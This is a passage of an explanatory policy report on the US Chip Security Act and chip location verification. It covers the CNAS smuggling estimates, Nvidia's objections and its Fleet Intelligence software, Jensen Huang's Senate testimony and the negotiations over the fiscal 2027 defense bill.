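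Under the same exceptions, Commerce also need not require a hardware-based location mechanism, apply the rules to a factory that makes chips designed by others, or cover chips outside the market for AI data centers. The July and August drafts also let Commerce waive the requirements, with seven days' notice to Congress, if foreign chips were undermining the law's goals and extending US controls to those chips had not solved the problem.

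### The June 2025 smuggling estimate

The best-known number in the debate over the bill comes from a working paper that CNAS published on June 11, 2025, about a month after Cotton introduced his version. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In their 2023 paper, they had estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted smuggling effort.

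They had better evidence this time. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including the $120 million Malaysian order and another worth $103 million. Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Listings with stock figures averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which would imply roughly 100,000 chips across all 132 listings. Grunewald and Fist thought that some listings were probably fake and that the largest sales never appeared online, so they treated the search mainly as evidence that a market existed.

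The estimate itself comes from a simulation that draws each uncertain quantity at random, many times over, and records the spread of results. It models the two smuggling routes from the 2023 work. For shell companies, the calculation is

chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12.

Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising controlled chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist used a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They also assumed one to ten cloud-company fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They put a 75 percent probability on the shell-company route being the only major one, 20 percent on both routes operating, and 5 percent on the whole framework being wrong.

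The estimate depends most on sales per vendor. The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which gives 117,000 chips a year, not far from the published median. But the average in the news reports was only about 200 chips a year per vendor, or 17 a month, the bottom of the range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell about 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist had reasons to assume higher sales, including single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips and reports of monthly orders in the hundreds. They also acknowledged that the press is more likely to notice large orders, and that they had probably underestimated the difficulty of smuggling because they modeled how it could succeed rather than how it could fail.

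The paper is inconsistent about how likely it is that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled. In one place the evidence "strongly suggests" it, and in another it is only more likely than not. The simulation supports only the weaker claim. By the paper's estimate, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For running models, the range was 1 to 30 percent, with a median of 6 percent.

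Advocates tend to leave out the uncertainty when they cite the number. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's endorsement of the bill gives 140,000 chips with no range. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That averages 225,000 a year, which is within the range that Grunewald and Fist gave for 2024. Even the low estimate of 10,000 chips is enough to justify better enforcement, so the case for location checks does not depend on the median being right.

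### What the CNAS authors endorsed

Grunewald and Fist thought the Bureau of Industry and Security was badly outmatched. It spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while they estimated smugglers' profits from just three reported cases at about $140 million. One US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Location verification was one of their six recommendations. They wanted chip designers to add it through a firmware update and set up landmark servers outside China. Buyers would verify their chips' location within a month of shipment, in place of a manual inspection, and repeat the check regularly. The owner would choose when to run the check. If a notable batch went missing, the designer would investigate and tell the Bureau. The Bureau could encourage verification through its existing licensing process by making periodic proof of location a condition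 of importing chips.

The other recommendations would help with what pings miss:

- Chip companies and distributors would vet buyers more thoroughly and tell the Bureau what they had done.
- Owners would notify the Bureau of any foreign transfer or relocation of more than 100 controlled items over three months.
- Intelligence agencies would map smuggling networks and share leads.
- Congress would reward whistleblowers with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf.
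- Congress would raise the Bureau's budget from $191 million to $313 million. Grunewald and Fist calculated that penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase.

The paper clearly endorses the technique, but it does not endorse the Chip Security Act. Its one sentence on the bill reports that legislation introduced in May would require location verification within six months, and that exporters would then have to report any chip no longer confirmed to be outside countries of concern. The bill's first text did not go that far on reporting, although the March 2026 version did. Elsewhere, Grunewald and Fist tell Congress what it should pass, including the whistleblower program and the larger budget. For location verification, they address chip companies and the Bureau, and argue that the Bureau needs no new law.

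Neither author was on CNAS's full-time staff. Grunewald was still at IAPS, and Fist, by then an adjunct fellow, ran emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank. Other CNAS writing supports export controls without discussing location checks. According to CNAS's summary of *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, and Lennart Heim argue that selling China the chips outright would reduce the US lead in AI for little benefit. Someone could agree with them and still think the Chip Security Act is a bad bill. Groups that endorse the bill include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FDD Action, a national security advocacy organization, which endorses it in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026).

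### What the bill leaves out of the 2024 proposals

The January 2024 report combined two functions: chips would prove facts about themselves, and they would stop working without a valid operating license, a renewable digital key. The Chip Security Act includes only the first function. The May 2025 text came closest to the second, because it would have had Commerce study how to check workloads and alter illegally acquired chips, and Commerce might later have required either. The July draft removed both topics from the study and added the clause on kill switches. Commerce could still consider "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use, so the study is not limited to location.

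Without a way to disable chips, the law would work mainly through their sellers. If a batch in Malaysia stops responding, Commerce can question the exporter, and the exporter can refuse to supply that buyer again. This is a reasonable way to stop a distributor who wants to stay in business. It does much less against a shell company that its owners plan to abandon after one large order, unless the seller spots warning signs first or investigators can find the owners.

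The bill also leaves out most of the physical security that the January 2024 report described as necessary against covert smugglers. The June 2026 amendment clarifies that Commerce need not require any location check that involves physically changing a chip. That makes the requirement much faster and cheaper to meet, but the checks would then depend on how well today's chips already protect their private keys.

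## Industry objections, the replies and the negotiations of late 2026

Nvidia would have to supply the firmware for location checks on its chips, so the Chip Security Act depends heavily on a company that was reluctant to see it pass. Nvidia argued publicly against built-in controls on chips, and its trade association opposed the bill outright.

### Evidence of smuggling

In May 2025, the month Cotton and Huizenga introduced the bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smugglers taking the company's AI chips to China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* described the bill as a demand that he prove that claim.

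Nvidia was poorly placed to know whether its chips were being smuggled. It sells them to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies, and nobody routinely checked afterward where those systems were. A lack of evidence could mean that there was little smuggling or that few people had looked for it.

Grunewald and Fist's June 2025 paper cited arrests in Singapore and listings on Chinese marketplaces, which were evidence of smuggling whatever the true total was. The bill would also have tested Huang's claim directly, because location checks would have shown whether nearly every chip was where its buyer said it was, for a small fraction of what the chips cost.

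### Backdoors and kill switches

In May 2025 Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who became one of the bill's sponsors, told Reuters that he would propose two sets of rules, one for tracking chips and one for preventing chips without a proper export license from booting up. The boot-up rule resembles CNAS's operating license. Huizenga's bill required only location verification, but ideas for disabling chips were now part of the same debate.

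Nvidia responded in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, shortly after Chinese authorities had summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any way for outsiders to disable them and argued that adding one would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The denial was useful in Beijing as well as Washington because some buyers suspected that such features already existed.

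Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which CNAS had also cited as a design to avoid. The US government introduced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt communications in a way that still let officials read them. It relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds the keys needed to decrypt the user's messages. Anyone who stole those keys could read the messages too. Researchers also found flaws in the system, and users distrusted it because officials had access.

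This analogy partly applies to operating licenses. A license issuer would be a central point of failure, although it could not read anyone's data. An attacker who stole the issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips, and one who shut the issuer down for long enough could stop honest customers' chips from working as their licenses expired.

The Clipper analogy is much weaker for location checks. The landmark server holds only public keys, which cannot sign anything. As long as the manufacturer keeps no copy of the private key, an attacker has no equivalent of Clipper's escrowed keys to steal.

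| | Operating license | Ping-based location check | On-site audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider stop the chip? | Yes, by refusing to renew the license | No | No |
| What could an attacker do by taking over the central system? | Stop honest users' chips or license smuggled ones | Cause false alarms or hide smuggled chips | Falsify the audit records |
| Does the March 2026 bill require it? | No | Only if Commerce chooses it | Only if Commerce chooses it |

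Some risk remains even without a kill switch. New firmware can introduce flaws, and a badly written location check could let an attacker into the machine that runs it. Foreign intelligence services would also value the record of chip locations and users that the bill lets Commerce keep. On-site audits would create much the same record as ping-based checks. These risks are reasons to limit what officials store and to let outside researchers test the firmware.

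Nvidia also listed uses for its processors, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines, game consoles, supercomputers and AI infrastructure. A remote shutdown would be dangerous in some of these, but the list has little to do with this bill, whose later drafts let the Commerce Department exclude chips for markets other than AI data centers. Supercomputers and AI infrastructure are the examples most likely to contain covered chips.

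Nvidia's post does not directly discuss whether a chip should report its location. It mentions "find my phone" only to reject the comparison with a kill switch, because such features are optional and under the user's control. Nvidia could therefore offer optional location software without contradicting the post. A legal requirement would remove the customer's choice, even if the software were identical.

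### Trust among foreign buyers

Nvidia also warned that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A cloud company in Malaysia might accept a location check today but worry that Washington would later demand a way to switch off its chips. The company could then buy from a supplier outside the United States, and Commerce would no longer be able to track its purchases.

The bill's clause on kill switches does not fully resolve this worry. Because the clause does not ban them, a foreign buyer has to trust future administrations as well as the present one. A ban would reassure such a buyer more, but it would also rule out the operating licenses that CNAS proposed in January 2024.

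CNAS instead compares accepting a location check with getting no chips. Under the conditional licensing in its December 2024 paper, a buyer in Vietnam who declined the check would probably be refused a license, so accepting it would leave the buyer better off. This argument holds only if Commerce loosens its rules in return, and the bill just calls for reports on whether it could. If Commerce added location checks and kept every existing restriction, buyers would bear a new burden without any benefit.

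Chinese buyers have the most reason to distrust a US location check, but less of Nvidia's business now depends on them. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200 chips in China and has told investors to expect no revenue there. It still made $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. The buyers whose trust matters more for this bill are in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and other regions where Nvidia can still sell its best products.

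### Whether the checks would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) contrasts that description with Foster's account to *MIT Technology Review* in November. Foster said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this."

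Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he is a sponsor of the bill and says Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). But his account agrees with what independent experts told Reuters in May 2025, that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Foster also has some relevant expertise, since he worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer chips.

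The objection that ping-based checks are untested is fair at the scale the bill would need. A basic version works on the H100, but nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might be trying to cheat. Trade associations have asked for validation at global scale before any mandate, which nobody can do without first deploying the checks widely. Commerce could address this by starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, and the June 2026 amendment would let it set different requirements for different regions.

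The industry's "potentially infeasible" objection is harder to defend against the text that the House committee passed that same month. As Rehman quotes it, the text requires Commerce to rely on techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and it counts periodic audits as a valid method. Commerce has been sending inspectors to foreign buyers for years. If pings did not work, it could require audits instead and still comply with the law. This flexibility answers the industry's objection, but it also means that the law might produce no new technology.

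### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software for data-center chips. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, let customers monitor their own chips and could also report the chips' location. In its letter three months later, the SIA called location tracking potentially infeasible.

The tool became mandatory for some customers after a scandal in November 2026. Huang briefly left his post over an undisclosed affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy or that Megaspeed diverted chips. On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs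 gain traction* (2026).

On November 30 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (specialist cloud providers that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence. Faisal reports that the software can track their processors for US government audits. For these customers, Fleet Intelligence is no longer the optional, user-controlled kind of software that Nvidia defended in August 2025, although it still isn't a kill switch.

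The requirement is well suited to detecting smuggling through cloud companies that act as fronts. If such a company has to run the software on every chip it buys, diverted chips will either report from the wrong place or stop reporting. Nvidia can then ask for an explanation before it fills the next order.

It does much less about shell companies, which buy from distributors and are not Nvidia's neocloud customers. In *Jensen Huang hearing*, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report Huang's view that diversion happens further down the supply chain, after manufacturers have built the chips into computers. He said the software was designed to verify chips beyond Nvidia's immediate customers. Smugglers are the customers least likely to accept it, and Huang said that not every customer or country necessarily would.

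Location data from Fleet Intelligence also can't reveal remote rentals like iFlyTek's. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang about cloud companies whose users might have links to China's military. Huang replied that the users were not his customers, and that identifying them was "a real problem for the world, for us."

Nvidia's earlier dealings with Megaspeed show that physical inspections still matter. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes during data-center inspections. Chips in boxes cannot answer a ping, so a monitoring system would list them as unresponsive, and someone would still have to open the boxes in person.

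A company policy is also easier to change than a law. Nvidia decides which customers must install the software, and it loses revenue when it cuts one of them off. The Chip Security Act would put Commerce in charge of the standard and apply it to Nvidia's competitors as well. Nvidia might then use Fleet Intelligence to comply, if Commerce judged it reliable enough.

### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. His statement ended the dispute between Nvidia and the bill's supporters over whether smuggling was happening. Huang still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers were not sending chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.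 A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion. Huang answered that the statements were not lies, because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. That doesn't explain the earlier statements, which covered all of Nvidia's customers.

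His support for new measures was narrower than his admission might suggest. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, named no bill. He promised that Nvidia would share information with the government, and described steps the company was taking itself:

- deploying Fleet Intelligence;
- creating the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence;
- setting up a board committee on national security and export controls;
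- having the chief security officer report directly to him.

He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that stopping it requires a partnership between industry and government. Such a partnership could operate under the Chip Security Act or be purely voluntary. His only comment on legislation in general was that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

Neither Huang's written statement nor his exchange with Senator Jim Banks at the hearing amounts to an endorsement of the Chip Security Act, although the exchange could give that impression. Banks, an Indiana Republican, complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" He was talking about his own legislation to limit chip sales, not about location verification, and Faisal reports that Huang said he did not recall the comment. *Transcript of Nvidia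 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's opening concern with both smuggling and remote access to chips in Southeast Asia, so senators were questioning Huang about several policies at once.

### The defense bill for fiscal 2027

By then the bill's best chance of becoming law was as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Members had moved in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to it. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*),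 and negotiators had to agree on a single text.

The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

Scott's position mattered because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate. On December 3 he signaled support for the three bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Warren also backed all three.

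The White House's position was less clear. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips, but the administration had also supported Nvidia's successful effort in 2025 to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill. On December 1, 2026, President Trump played down the proposed limits on Blackwell exports and said of Huang, "We have to let him get back to business" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). Two days later, a White House spokesman told *Newsweek* that the most advanced chips must not go to "Chinese shell companies". This statement supported the purpose of the Chip Security Act but did not commit the president to the bill.

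The agreement to include the act left its wording open. Warren said that any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it is going to, a requirement well beyond any version of the bill. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which is closer to the drafts that accept audits instead of pings. The final wording will also determine whether exporters must report every chip that fails a check, as in the March 2026 version, or only if Commerce chooses to require it, as in the June amendment. Bloomberg had reported that the final text could come within days, but congressional leaders had not released it as of December 4.
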